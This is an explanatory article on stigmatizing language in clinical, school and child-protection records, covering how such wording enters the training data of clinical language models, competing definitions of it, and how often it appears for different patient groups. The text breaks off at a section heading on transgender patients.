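# Stigmatizing language in institutional records as training data for AI models

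## Institutional records and how models are trained on them

Hospitals, schools and social services keep records about the people they deal with. These records combine codes, measurements and tick-boxes with free text in which one person describes another. Some of this text is false, and some contains stigmatizing language, meaning wording that casts doubt on, blames or belittles the person described, beyond what the facts require. Developers train AI language models on such records, and institutions use models to read and write them, so a way of describing people could pass from one person's file into a model and then into other people's files.

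The difference in wording can be slight. Here is an invented emergency department note in a stigmatizing version:

> 52-year-old diabetic, here again, third visit this year. Claims foot pain is 9/10 but was on her phone when I walked in. Non-compliant with insulin, let it run out three weeks ago. No-showed two clinic appointments. Refused admission, insists she has to get home to her kids.

And in a neutral version:

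> 52-year-old woman with diabetes, third visit this year. Reports foot pain 9/10; was using her phone when I came in. No insulin for three weeks, since her supply ran out. Missed two clinic appointments. Declined admission; says she needs to be at home with her children.

Both versions of the note contain the same facts, but a colleague who reads the stigmatizing one will probably doubt the woman's pain and blame her for running out of insulin. Neither version records why she ran out, and her insurance may have lapsed. The diagnosis code, pain score and count of missed appointments in the hospital's database would be the same whichever version the doctor typed.

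### Who writes the records, and for whom

Doctors, nurses, therapists and hospital social workers all write clinical notes. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIMIC-IV-Note* that although structured forms have spread for decades, clinicians still rely on free text to communicate with each other, inform patients and set down plans for care. A discharge summary is a long narrative of why a patient came in, what happened in hospital and what should happen next. Insurers also use notes to decide what to pay, and lawyers go through them after something has gone wrong. A note that a patient "refused admission" informs the next doctor, and it also protects the writer if the patient later loses her foot.

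Teachers write school reports for parents and for the child's next teacher. A pupil's file may also contain incident reports and assessments for extra support, and staff write some of these to justify a decision the school has made or wants to make.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Canadian child protection agency whose workers keep case files documenting all information about a family, including discussions inside and outside the agency, services delivered, and their own observations. Workers also write a service plan with goals and the reasons for them. In one paraphrased example, a parent is to learn to control his anger because the children have seen their parents fight. According to *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), which used the same kind of file, such notes can serve as evidence in legal proceedings.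 A worker who may have to defend a decision in court has a motive to write down whatever supports it.

Institutional records mix observation and judgement. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) uses investigation narratives that caseworkers in one Midwestern US state wrote under time pressure. Some narratives cite a positive drug test, while others pass on a neighbour's worry about possible drug use in the home. Both kinds of information appear as ordinary sentences, and the reader has to work out which of them anybody checked.

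### Copy-forward

Clinicians often write a new note by pasting in text from an earlier one and updating it, a practice called copy-forward. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplication across 104 million notes on almost 2 million adult patients at Penn Medicine, a hospital system in Philadelphia, from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already occurred in the same patient's record. Of roughly 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicated, and a little under half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

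The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection begins in January 2015 and the earliest notes had few earlier notes to match. The method also misses paraphrase and counts some shared templates as copying, so the overall rate has errors in both directions. The notes come from one hospital system with many trainees, which may not be typical. Still, correcting for these problems would probably not make copying rare.

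Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this copying to the software rather than to laziness. The software requires a separate document for every encounter, and copying is the main way to keep old but relevant information in view. But copying also spreads errors until there are too many copies to correct. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a review of AI in critical care, cites an audit in which 92.7% of trainee doctors' progress notes contained copied content and 58% of the copied notes had documentation errors. "Non-compliant with insulin" can be copied into notes under the names of clinicians who never met the woman. A training collection that keeps every note will contain the phrase once for each time somebody pasted it, and repetition affects what a model learns.

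### Learning by predicting words

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a probability for each word that could come next or fill a gap. In training, a program hides a word in real text and compares the model's probabilities with the word the author wrote.

If a model is filling in the blank in "Patient ___ foot pain is 9/10" and gives "claims", the word the doctor wrote, a probability of 5%, its error is usually scored as the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.0. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "claims" more probable in similar sentences. At a probability of 20%, the error would be about 1.6. Over billions of words, the model learns grammar, medical facts and habits of phrasing through these same small adjustments. The score depends only on how probable the model considered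 the word the doctor wrote, not on whether the patient was in pain or whether "claims" was a fair word to use.

Language models commonly learn to predict words in one of two ways. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills gaps using the words on both sides. GPT-type models predict the next word from only the preceding ones, which also lets them write text. Both work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually count training text in tokens.

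This first, general stage is called pretraining. Continued pretraining repeats the same exercise on raw text from a single field. The standard clinical example is ClinicalBERT, which Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues made by training BERT further on about 2 million hospital notes (*Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, 2019). The work took 17 or 18 days on one graphics processor.

The notes came from MIMIC, a family of de-identified record collections from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that is used in much clinical language research. The MIMIC-III edition covers intensive care between 2001 and 2012 and includes 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns, according to *Hurtful Words* (2020). A later release, MIMIC-IV-Note, has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. De-identification removes names and other identifying details,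 which MIMIC-IV-Note replaces with three underscores, but it doesn't change the tone of a sentence. In *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) searched the MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for suspect keywords and labelled a sample of the matches, marking 609 passages as expressing disbelief of the patient. Because the sample was targeted, this count doesn't give a rate for the whole collection, but it does show that the summaries contain such language.

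Fine-tuning comes after pretraining. Developers give the model examples of a particular task with the right answers and adjust its parameters again, using much less data than in pretraining. Alsentzer and colleagues used about 11,000 examples to fine-tune ClinicalBERT to judge whether one clinical statement follows from another. It reached 80.8% accuracy, against 77.6% for ordinary BERT with the same fine-tuning. On two tests of finding names and other identifying details in notes, ClinicalBERT did slightly worse than BERT. The researchers attribute this to the placeholders that replace names in MIMIC, which make its sentences different in form from those in the tests, but they did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, the model learned a harmless peculiarity of its records that nobody meant to teach it.

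### Four uses of a record

A model can be trained on the text of a record, trained to predict a label taken from the record, given the record as input when it is used, or used to write the record. Claims about stigmatizing language in AI often conflate these uses, and evidence about one supports few conclusions about the others.

When a model learns from the text of institutional records, their wording may shape its parameters, and through them how it treats people who appear nowhere in those records. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, and want to find biased wording in pretraining and fine-tuning data before models amplify it.

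Labels are the answers that a model learns to predict. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, drew five tasks from 668,331 notes at NYU Langone Health in New York: predicting readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay, coding of other illnesses, and denial of insurance claims. Without fine-tuning, both general and clinical models did poorly on every task except predicting death. Some of these labels record events, such as a death, while others record decisions, such as an insurer's denial of a claim. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) similarly used case notes and risk scores to predict how families' cases ended. A model trained to predict decisions learns to reproduce what an institution did, and it could learn a prejudiced pattern of decisions even from politely worded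 notes.

Input is the text a model is given when someone uses it. Perron and colleagues used an open model with 20 billion parameters, run on local machines, to read investigation narratives and list the substances involved. Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to check case notes for progress towards service plan goals. Neither group trained its model on the files, so if a harsh sentence in a file had changed an answer, the cause would have been the input, whatever the training data contained.

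The summaries, draft notes and reports that models write can themselves become training text. *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* describes how a University of Florida team used its model GatorTronGPT to write 20 billion words of synthetic clinical text, then trained other models on it. In a more ordinary case, a doctor signs a model's draft, a colleague copies it into a later note, and a developer collects it some years later.

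### Models trained on records

Several hospital systems have trained models on far more data than MIMIC contains. *A large language model for electronic health records* introduced GatorTron, which was trained on a decade of notes from over 126 clinical departments at the University of Florida's health system. Jiang and colleagues trained their Lang1 models on a mix of NYU Langone notes and internet text. *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced Apollo, which was trained on a combination of notes, images and coded events from a major US hospital system.

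The models trained on the most patients' records come from Epic, a US company that sells record software to hospitals. Epic pools de-identified data from its customers in a collection called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a model trained on part of Cosmos. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor.

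| Model | Records in its training data | Free text? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | About 2 million notes from MIMIC-III | Yes | Alsentzer and colleagues |
| GatorTron | 290 million notes on 2.5 million patients, University of Florida, 2011–2021; over 82 billion words | Yes | *A large language model for electronic health records* |
| GatorTronGPT | 82 billion words of University of Florida clinical text, plus 195 billion words of general English | Yes | *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* |
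| Lang1 | 80 billion tokens from NYU Langone, plus 627 billion from the internet | Yes | Jiang and colleagues |
| Apollo | 25 billion records on 7.2 million patients over three decades (part of them held out for testing) | Yes, with images and coded events | Zhang and colleagues |
| Comet | 115 billion events from 118 million patients in Cosmos | No | Waxler and colleagues |
| Curiosity-0826-4B | 289 billion tokens from 172 million patients in Cosmos | No | Nagarathnam and colleagues |

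The Epic models predict the next event in a patient's history much as other models predict the next word. Curiosity's vocabulary has 14,704 tokens, which represent things like part of a drug code, a range of laboratory values, or the passing of six months. It has no token for "claims" or "insists", so the two versions of the invented note would produce the same sequence. The models trained on the most patients are therefore the least exposed to stigmatizing sentences, and the concern applies mainly to models trained on one hospital system's notes. If Florida's clinicians copy text at the Philadelphia rate, about half of GatorTron's 82 billion clinical words repeat earlier ones, unless the team's preprocessing removed the repeats.

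Records can still contain judgements when free text is left out. The US diagnosis codes, for example, include entries for noncompliance with treatment and for malingering. Moon and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that risk tools in child welfare predicted maltreatment using a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers, which somebody first had to judge.

### Whether general-purpose models have seen such records

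Outsiders mostly do not know what the models behind products such as ChatGPT were trained on. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (2026) names training sources such as MIMIC-III and research articles for four biomedical models, but reports that ChatGPT's specific sources are undisclosed. Meta has said a little more about Llama 3.1, which was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, all from publicly available datasets, according to *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*.

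There is reason to think that real patient notes make up at most a small part of such data. Hospitals do not put records on the open web, which, according to UF Health, is partly why the Florida researchers had to prepare their own data. MIMIC is open only to people who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. But published case reports and textbooks contain sample notes that a web crawl can pick up. Notes are also for sale. HealthVerity, a US data company, offers a dataset built from more than 2.5 billion de-identified clinical notes for research and commercial use. Its announcement is evidence that a market exists, but not that any developer of general-purpose models has bought from the company.

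A model may not need patient notes to learn stigmatizing vocabulary. Harrigian and colleagues fine-tuned both ordinary BERT and ClinicalBERT to classify stigmatizing passages, and the two performed about equally well, although only ClinicalBERT had previously trained on hospital notes. This makes it hard to trace a general-purpose model's phrasing to any particular source. Researchers can compare ClinicalBERT before and after its training on the MIMIC hospital notes, but only the developer of a closed model could run that comparison.

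## What counts as stigmatizing language

Tracing stigmatizing language from records into a model requires first deciding which sentences count. Wording that doubts, blames or belittles someone is stigmatizing only if it goes beyond what the facts require. "Tested positive for cocaine" may make later readers think less of a patient, but if the result is correct and bears on her treatment, the doctor has to record it in some form. In practice, a disparaging sentence is stigmatizing if another sentence could give the next reader the same facts without the slight, whatever the writer intended.

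Researchers have used both narrower and wider definitions. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines stigmatizing language as discrimination directed at a specific group of people, a place or a nation. That definition would miss "claims foot pain is 9/10", which mentions no group. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) includes any language with negative connotations, which would cover the cocaine result.

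Researchers also disagree about whom a sentence can stigmatize. Landi and colleagues told their annotators to mark a term as neutral if it described a relative, whereas Harrigian and colleagues counted "mother declines vaccines" as a negative statement. This matters little for most hospital notes but a lot for child protection files, where the writer is often judging the parents. The definition above covers anyone a record describes.

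### Doubt, blame and maligning

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how models react to stigmatizing notes. They sorted the language into three types and wrote each test note in a stigmatizing and a neutral version. These pairs come from their notes (an exchange transfusion replaces a patient's blood with a donor's and is a treatment for sickle cell disease; pregabalin is a drug for nerve pain):

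| Type | What the wording does | Stigmatizing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Questions the person's word about symptoms, pain or history | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | Faults the person for missed treatment or a bad outcome, and leaves out what stood in the way | "has also refused exchange transfusions" | "has chosen not to receive exchange transfusions" |
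| Maligning | Degrades the person's character, often through a stereotype | "is demanding a prescription for pregabalin" | "is hoping to get a prescription for pregabalin" |

A note can malign a patient without using a rude word. The stigmatizing note about a man with sickle cell disease includes the details that he spent the previous afternoon "hanging out with friends outside McDonald's" and that his girlfriend is lying on the hospital bed with her shoes on. Both details could be true, but they don't help anyone treat his pain, and they make him easy to look down on.

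Neutral versions are hard to write, and some of the pairs do not state the same facts. "Poor effort with range of motion testing" becomes "limited by discomfort", which replaces one explanation with another. "Frequently overuses oxycodone" becomes "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", which changes the frequency, a detail a pharmacist would want to know. A stricter rewrite of the movement test would record how far the knee bent and what the patient said when it stopped. Anyone who rewrites records before training a model on them risks making sentences kinder but less accurate.

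### Other schemes

Harrigian and colleagues labelled about 10,000 passages from two hospital systems, using three categories. *Credibility and obstinacy* covers disbelief ("claims to see a therapist") and descriptions of the patient as inflexible ("insists on being admitted"). *Compliance* covers statements about whether the patient followed medical advice. *Descriptors* covers words for behaviour and manner, from "drug-seeking" to "pleasant".

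These categories match doubt, blame and maligning only loosely. Disbelief is a form of doubt, but calling a patient inflexible is closer to maligning. The negative descriptors include "poor historian", a stock phrase that expresses doubt about a patient who gives an unclear account of their illness. Compliance is a poor match for blame because its negative label covers any failure to follow advice, however politely the doctor describes it. In notes from Johns Hopkins, the annotators gave that label to 209 of 216 uses of "refused" and to 197 of 220 uses of "declined". The number of these labels therefore mostly reflects how many patients did not follow advice, and it would hardly fall if every doctor wrote "declined" instead of "refused".

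An earlier scheme, in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021), came from reading 600 notes by 138 physicians without a word list. It has five categories of negative language: questioning the patient's credibility, disapproving of their reasoning or self-care, stereotyping by race or class, portraying the patient as difficult, and stressing the doctor's authority. *Words Do No Harm*, a Hopkins CIM article about the study, illustrates the last category with "She was told to discontinue". That phrase can belittle a patient, but it doesn't clearly fit under doubt, blame or maligning. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) instead divides stigmatizing language into labelling someone as other, blaming them, and invoking danger, as when a note calls a distressed patient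 "combative".

Huang and colleagues drew on Harrigian's scheme and on a 2026 taxonomy by McArthur, Ahmad and colleagues, *How Words Discredit*. Huang's three types are closer to a selection from this earlier work than to a rival scheme. Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha co-wrote all four papers (Park's, Harrigian's, McArthur's and Huang's), so the resemblance between the schemes is weaker evidence than it would be if four independent groups had reached the same result.

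### Praise that privileges some patients

Doctors also compliment patients in their notes. Harrigian and colleagues label phrases such as "lovely 80 year old woman" positive, and Landi and colleagues call such wording privileging. Under the definition above, a compliment does not stigmatize the patient who receives it. Any harm comes from the comparison with patients who are not complimented. If doctors call some patients pleasant and say nothing about the manner of others, the omission becomes informative, both to colleagues and to a model that learns which words go together.

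Doctors also praise disadvantaged patients. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* compared notes on 511 patients with serious mental illness and 511 patients without, matched by age, sex and race. Compliments or approval appeared in 16.8% of the notes on patients with mental illness and 8.0% of the others. Some of those doctors may have given praise because they had expected worse. Harrigian and colleagues noticed something similar in phrases such as "not combative or belligerent", which they labelled neutral although it suggests that the writer expected hostility.

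The line between neutral and positive language is also unclear. Park and colleagues count minimizing blame as positive language, and Hopkins CIM gives the example of a patient who "has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated". By the neutral twin test, that is just the accurate way to write "noncompliant with iron".

### What the term leaves out

Stigmatizing language in records includes insults, but most of it contains none. Harrigian and colleagues consider it closest to microaggressions, slights that the speaker may not notice, but point out two differences. Most abusive speech is better left unsaid, whereas a doctor has to write something about a patient's missed insulin. Also, a microaggression usually contains some sign of the group it is aimed at, while a doctor can write "claims" or "refused" about anyone.

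To test whether writers use potentially stigmatizing words differently for different groups, researchers tried to predict patients' race and sex from a model's internal representation of each word in its sentence. After they replaced gendered words such as "he" and "wife", the predictions were no better, in all but one setting, than predictions from simple facts such as the keyword and the medical specialty. So if writers treat groups differently, they probably differ more in how often they use these words than in how they use them. A filter for slurs would miss nearly all of this language. Zhou and colleagues found that even a general dictionary of positive and negative words rates "claim" and "insist" as neutral.

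Facts can also offend. ICD10monitor's *Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records by Healthcare Providers* reports that about 10% of patients felt judged or offended by their notes, and raises the question of whether accurate words like "obese" should be removed. A patient's offence is a reason to reconsider a sentence, but it does not make the sentence stigmatizing. One of Huang and colleagues' notes gives a man's body mass index as 40, which his doctor needs to know. The stigmatizing version also calls him "morbidly obese", which changes the tone but adds no information.

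A false statement can be polite. If a woman drinks one glass of wine a month and her note says that she "enjoys wine most evenings", the error may hurt her more than a sceptical word such as "claims" would. A search for harsh words will not find this kind of error, so someone has to ask the patient.

Doctors also write down what patients say about stigma. Harrigian and colleagues excluded the passage "does not want providers to think she's malingering" (faking an illness). The passage contains a suspect word, but it records the woman's fear of being disbelieved, and deleting it would remove evidence of the problem. But doctors can also quote patients in a stigmatizing way. If a doctor writes that a man missed his pills because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, the quotation marks cast doubt on the man's explanation.

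### Testimonial injustice

Language that casts doubt on what someone says can reflect testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's 2007 term for giving someone's word too little credit because of who they are. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues apply the idea to clinical notes in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025). They look for insinuations that a patient is not truthful (as in "claims") or is not competent to report their own experience (as in "poor historian").

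A doctor can use doubting language without committing testimonial injustice. She may have a good reason for doubt, such as a blood alcohol level that contradicts what the patient told her, though she could still record both facts without writing "claims". A doctor can also disbelieve a patient because of his race and withhold a painkiller, yet write a courteous note. A single use of "claims" therefore proves very little, and the evidence has to come from comparing many notes about patients who are alike except in race or sex.

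Wording can also pass the injustice on. A colleague with no prejudice may believe the patient less after reading the note, and she cannot tell whether the first doctor's doubt was fair.

### Hard cases

**"Refused"** helps protect the writer after a bad outcome, but "declined" protects them equally well, and "declined after I explained the risk of amputation" protects them better. So "refused" usually fails the test, although many doctors who write it intend no criticism of the patient.

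In notes, "claims" usually expresses disbelief. Harrigian's annotators judged that it did in 311 of 333 uses across both hospital systems. They judged the same of only 52 of 106 uses of "claim", which often has nothing to do with the patient's honesty.

Milder verbs are harder to classify. *Beyond Words*, a 2026 paper on teaching medical students, suggests comparing a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording presents the pain as the patient's account rather than as a fact. However, a pain score is always the patient's account, and clinicians routinely write "states" and "reports" for whatever a patient tells them. A doctor who uses these verbs for everything is probably not expressing doubt, but one who uses them only for pain, or only for some patients, may well be. A reader can't tell which is the case from a single sentence.

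**"Noncompliant"** combines a fact with a judgement. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the number of days on which the patient took the medicine. CLOSLER, a website for clinicians, recommends phrases such as "experiencing challenges", which are kind but give the next doctor less information than "noncompliant" did. A note such as "Took 12 of 30 doses; could not afford the refill" is kinder and more useful. Doctors also use "noncompliant" without judgement to describe a stiff lung or bladder.

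"Resistance" can describe a patient who argues with advice, a bacterium that survives an antibiotic, or a joint that is hard to bend. Readers can tell these uses apart only from the surrounding words. Landi and colleagues found that the meaning of "difficult" also depends on context. It was neutral in "a difficult extraction" during a birth and stigmatizing in "a difficult historian". Their annotators also marked "argumentative" as neutral when a man's wife had reported it, which seems right because a sudden change in temper can be a symptom.

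**"Wheelchair-bound"** is mildly belittling because it describes a wheelchair as confining a person when it actually helps them move around. The term doesn't imply doubt or blame. "Uses a wheelchair" avoids the problem but may lose information, because some wheelchair users can walk a little and others can't stand. If that difference matters for the patient's care, the writer should specify what the patient can do.

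People disagree about whether they should be described with **person-first or identity-first wording**. CLOSLER, following the American Diabetes Association, prefers "person with diabetes" to "diabetic" because the noun labels someone by their condition. Many autistic and Deaf people prefer identity-first wording, because "person with autism" suggests that autism is separate from the person and regrettable. *From Context to Care* (Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter, 2025) argues that no single form is correct, since members of the same group can have different preferences. Neither form is stigmatizing in itself. A writer can ask which one the patient prefers, but someone sorting millions of old notes can't, and should probably leave both forms alone.

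A sentence may be stigmatizing even if it contains no word that a list of suspect terms would flag. Haldar and colleagues imagine a note saying that a patient uses tobacco in cultural ceremonies and that her doctor warned her about the dangers of smoking. They suggest that this could stigmatize both her beliefs and the practice. That is debatable, since the warning may be sound medicine. The answer would depend on how often she smokes and whether the doctor asked.

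### How far experts agree

Landi and colleagues asked four people with clinical training (a specialist in high-risk pregnancy, a nurse practitioner, a nursing researcher and a medical student) to rate whether each of 62 terms from earlier studies was stigmatizing and whether it was privileging. They agreed 80.43% of the time about stigma but only 47.79% about privilege. After correcting for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.77 and 0.40. Clinicians apparently share a sense of which words put a patient down, but agree much less about which words give a patient an advantage.

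Context helped annotators agree. When three clinicians labelled passages from real notes as stigmatizing, privileging or neutral, their agreement score was 0.86 on the 100 passages they all labelled. Using a similar measure on the Johns Hopkins notes, Harrigian and colleagues reported 0.87 for credibility and obstinacy and 0.93 for each of their other categories. Judging whether a doctor disbelieves a patient seems to take more interpretation than judging whether "unkempt" is unflattering.

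These scores probably overstate how much people agree about stigma. Landi's annotators had instructions to mark template text and remarks about relatives as neutral, and Harrigian's had a guide to the awkward cases for every keyword. High agreement shows that trained people can apply the same rules, but another team might have written different ones.

Different research teams do seem to write different lists of stigmatizing terms. Zhou and colleagues compared four published lexicons, which are lists of words and phrases for searching records. Together the lexicons contained 321 different terms, but only 45 appeared in more than one list and only three appeared in all four: "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent". Some of this disagreement is superficial. One lexicon came from guidance on how to talk about diabetes rather than from a study of records. Zhou and colleagues also counted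 "nonadherent" and "nonadherence" separately, so two lists can differ only in the form of a word. Even so, two researchers who search the same notes with different lists will find different sentences.

Research teams also discard many of their own candidate terms. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) reports cutting a list of stigmatizing labels from 180 terms to 83, with an annotator agreement of 0.75. The longer list included "challenging" and "invalid", which have many neutral uses in a hospital.

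### Who should decide

So far, clinicians have mostly decided what counts as stigmatizing language. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies, of which three interviewed clinicians and one interviewed patients. There are good reasons to rely on clinicians. They know that "denies chest pain" is a stock phrase and not an accusation, and they can tell which facts a colleague needs. The wording might also change their treatment decisions, and hospitals already allow them to see the notes.

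The main argument against relying on clinicians to identify stigmatizing language is that they are used to it. Beach told Hopkins CIM that physicians often react to her findings with "Oh, yeah! We do write that", and that some of the language had been normal for so long that physicians had stopped noticing it. Both Harrigian and Landi list their reliance on clinicians' judgement as a limitation.

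Patients notice stigmatizing language that clinicians no longer notice, and only they know whether they "refused" or were never properly asked. A US law that took effect in April 2021 requires clinicians to offer patients access to their notes, so patients can now read what is written about them. However, they may object to accurate facts or take offence at jargon such as "SOB", which means shortness of breath.

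One reason to ask the group being described is that some slights depend on a history that neither the doctor nor a single patient may know. An outsider could easily see nothing wrong with the sentence about ceremonial tobacco. But members of a group can disagree, as they do over identity-first wording, and an organisation that speaks for a group may not represent the views of most of its members.

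Which annotators should have the final say probably depends on what the labels are for. Researchers can test whether a phrase changes treatment without polling annotators, by giving clinicians or a model two versions of a note and comparing the decisions. But the person described has the strongest claim to be heard on whether a record is respectful. Haldar and colleagues ask research teams to say who they are and whether patients' views informed their work. Publishing every annotator's label instead of one agreed answer would also help, because later users could see where a nurse and a patient read the same sentence differently.

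## Who is described this way in medical records

Most clinical notes contain none of the words that researchers search for, and in the largest counts, fewer than one note in a hundred has any. A large ratio between two groups of patients therefore often compares two small rates. Clinicians use these words most about patients who have an addiction, several illnesses or nowhere to live, and in most US studies they use them more about Black patients than White patients. The evidence on women and on disabled people is much more limited.

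### How often the language appears

*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* searched 48,651 admission notes from 2018 at a Massachusetts teaching hospital, using terms from published guidance on diabetes, substance use and pain. It reports stigmatizing language in 2.5% of all notes. The rate was 6.9% in notes on patients with diabetes, 3.4% in notes on those with a substance use disorder and 0.7% in notes on those with chronic pain, each measured with the list for that condition. The paper also counts 1,293 uses of "refused" and 5,768 of "abuse", which seems too many for 1,197 flagged notes, so the rates probably rest on fewer terms than the lists contain.

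*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospitals for nine terms, including "combative", "belligerent" and "difficult patient". At least one term appeared in 0.6% of notes but in the records of 3.1% of patients, because one patient can have dozens of notes. The per-patient figure probably matters more to patients, since a later reader can open any note in the file.

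Broader definitions give far higher rates. Zolezzi, Elamin and colleagues (2026), in *Words Matter*, read 300 mental health notes from Qatar and found potentially stigmatizing language in 62.7%, but they counted identity-first wording such as "a schizophrenic patient". Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, used a trained classifier on the notes of 18,646 women giving birth at two hospitals in the northeastern US, and it flagged 49.3% of them. Their examples of authoritarian language include "Received patient awake and alert", which few patients would mind. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* reports a rate of 29% across 221 hospital stays, but 63 of the 66 flagged terms were "abuse". US diagnosis codes still use "opioid abuse", so some doctors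 were probably repeating the official name.

### Race

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, studied 40,113 history and physical notes, which clinicians write when they first assess a patient, from a Chicago teaching hospital. They looked for 15 descriptors, such as "refused", "agitated" and "not compliant", and used a classifier to discard irrelevant uses like "non-compliant balloon". About 8.2% of patients had at least one negative descriptor. The odds of having one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several further factors. The odds are the number of notes with a descriptor divided by the number without. When the wording is rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates. Being Black was associated with 5.6 more negative notes per 100 patients.

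The racial gap in the Massachusetts notes was smaller, at 0.67 percentage points overall. It was 2.11 points among patients with diabetes, 2.16 among those with a substance use disorder and 1.00 among those with chronic pain.

*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* counts only language that undermines a patient's credibility, in 13 million notes from a health system with five hospitals in the mid-Atlantic states. Terms such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" did this in 0.82% of notes. The rate was about 1.1% in notes on Black patients and 0.7% in notes on White patients. The adjusted odds ratio for Black patients compared with White patients was 1.29, which would add about two notes per thousand to the White patients' rate. The ratio was 1.50 for terms that cast doubt on a patient's competence to give a history and 1.16 for terms that cast doubt on their honesty.

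The researchers think these figures capture only a small part of the problem, because they did not count quotation marks or hearsay verbs such as "reports". In earlier work at a single clinic, they had found both more often in Black patients' notes. However, clinicians used "drug-seeking" and similar terms less often about Black patients than about others, possibly because they recognize that stereotype and avoid it.

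Other minority groups do not show the same pattern. In the 13 million notes, the adjusted odds of doubting language were lower for Asian patients than for White patients (0.85) and about equal for Hispanic patients (0.99). The New York study is the main exception to the pattern for Black patients. In that study, 4.7% of White patients had a listed term in their records, compared with 4.1% of Black and 2.1% of Hispanic patients, and White patients still had the highest odds after adjustment. One possible reason is that Gogia and colleagues left "refused" and "noncompliant" off their list, and those words dominate the Chicago count. White patients at a public hospital may also be poorer and sicker than White patients elsewhere, in ways the adjustment missed.

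| Records searched | Share with flagged language | Black compared with White patients | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,651 admission notes, Massachusetts | 2.5% of notes | 0.67 percentage points higher | *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* |
| 40,113 history and physical notes, Chicago | 8.2% of patients | Odds ratio 2.54 | Sun and colleagues |
| 13.1 million notes, mid-Atlantic states | 0.82% of notes (doubt only) | Odds ratio 1.29 | *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* |
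| 15.0 million notes, New York City | 0.6% of notes, 3.1% of patients | Lower: 4.1% against 4.7% of patients | Gogia and colleagues |
| 206,248 notes on 18,646 birth admissions, northeastern US | 49.3% of patients | Odds ratio 1.16 | Hulchafo and colleagues |

### Addiction, illness and poverty

Differences by diagnosis and living conditions are often larger than differences by race. In New York, 15.9% of patients who had been homeless and 15.3% of those with an alcohol or drug disorder had a listed term in their records, about five times the overall rate. After adjustment, the odds ratios were 2.4 for homelessness and 3.1 for addiction. In Chicago, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had 2.66 times the odds of privately insured patients, a gap as large as that between Black and White patients.

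*Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* found a similar pattern among 11,630 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, the collection used to train ClinicalBERT. Patients with opioid use disorder had 2.79 times the rate of stigmatizing labels per note and 3.80 times the rate of doubting words. Stigmatizing labels were also more frequent for patients with symptomatic HIV (2.59 times the rate) and obesity (1.98 times).

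Sickle cell disease mostly affects Black people in the US, causes severe pain and often requires opioids, so comparing these patients with other groups helps to separate the effects of race, pain and opioid use. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) found that these patients' odds of a negative descriptor were 2.46 times those of Black patients without the disease and 1.96 times those of patients with chronic pain, but similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder. The researchers infer that opioid use may matter more than race or pain. If so, doctors may describe people who take opioids for sickle cell disease much as they describe people with an addiction.

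### Transgender and other gender-expansive patients

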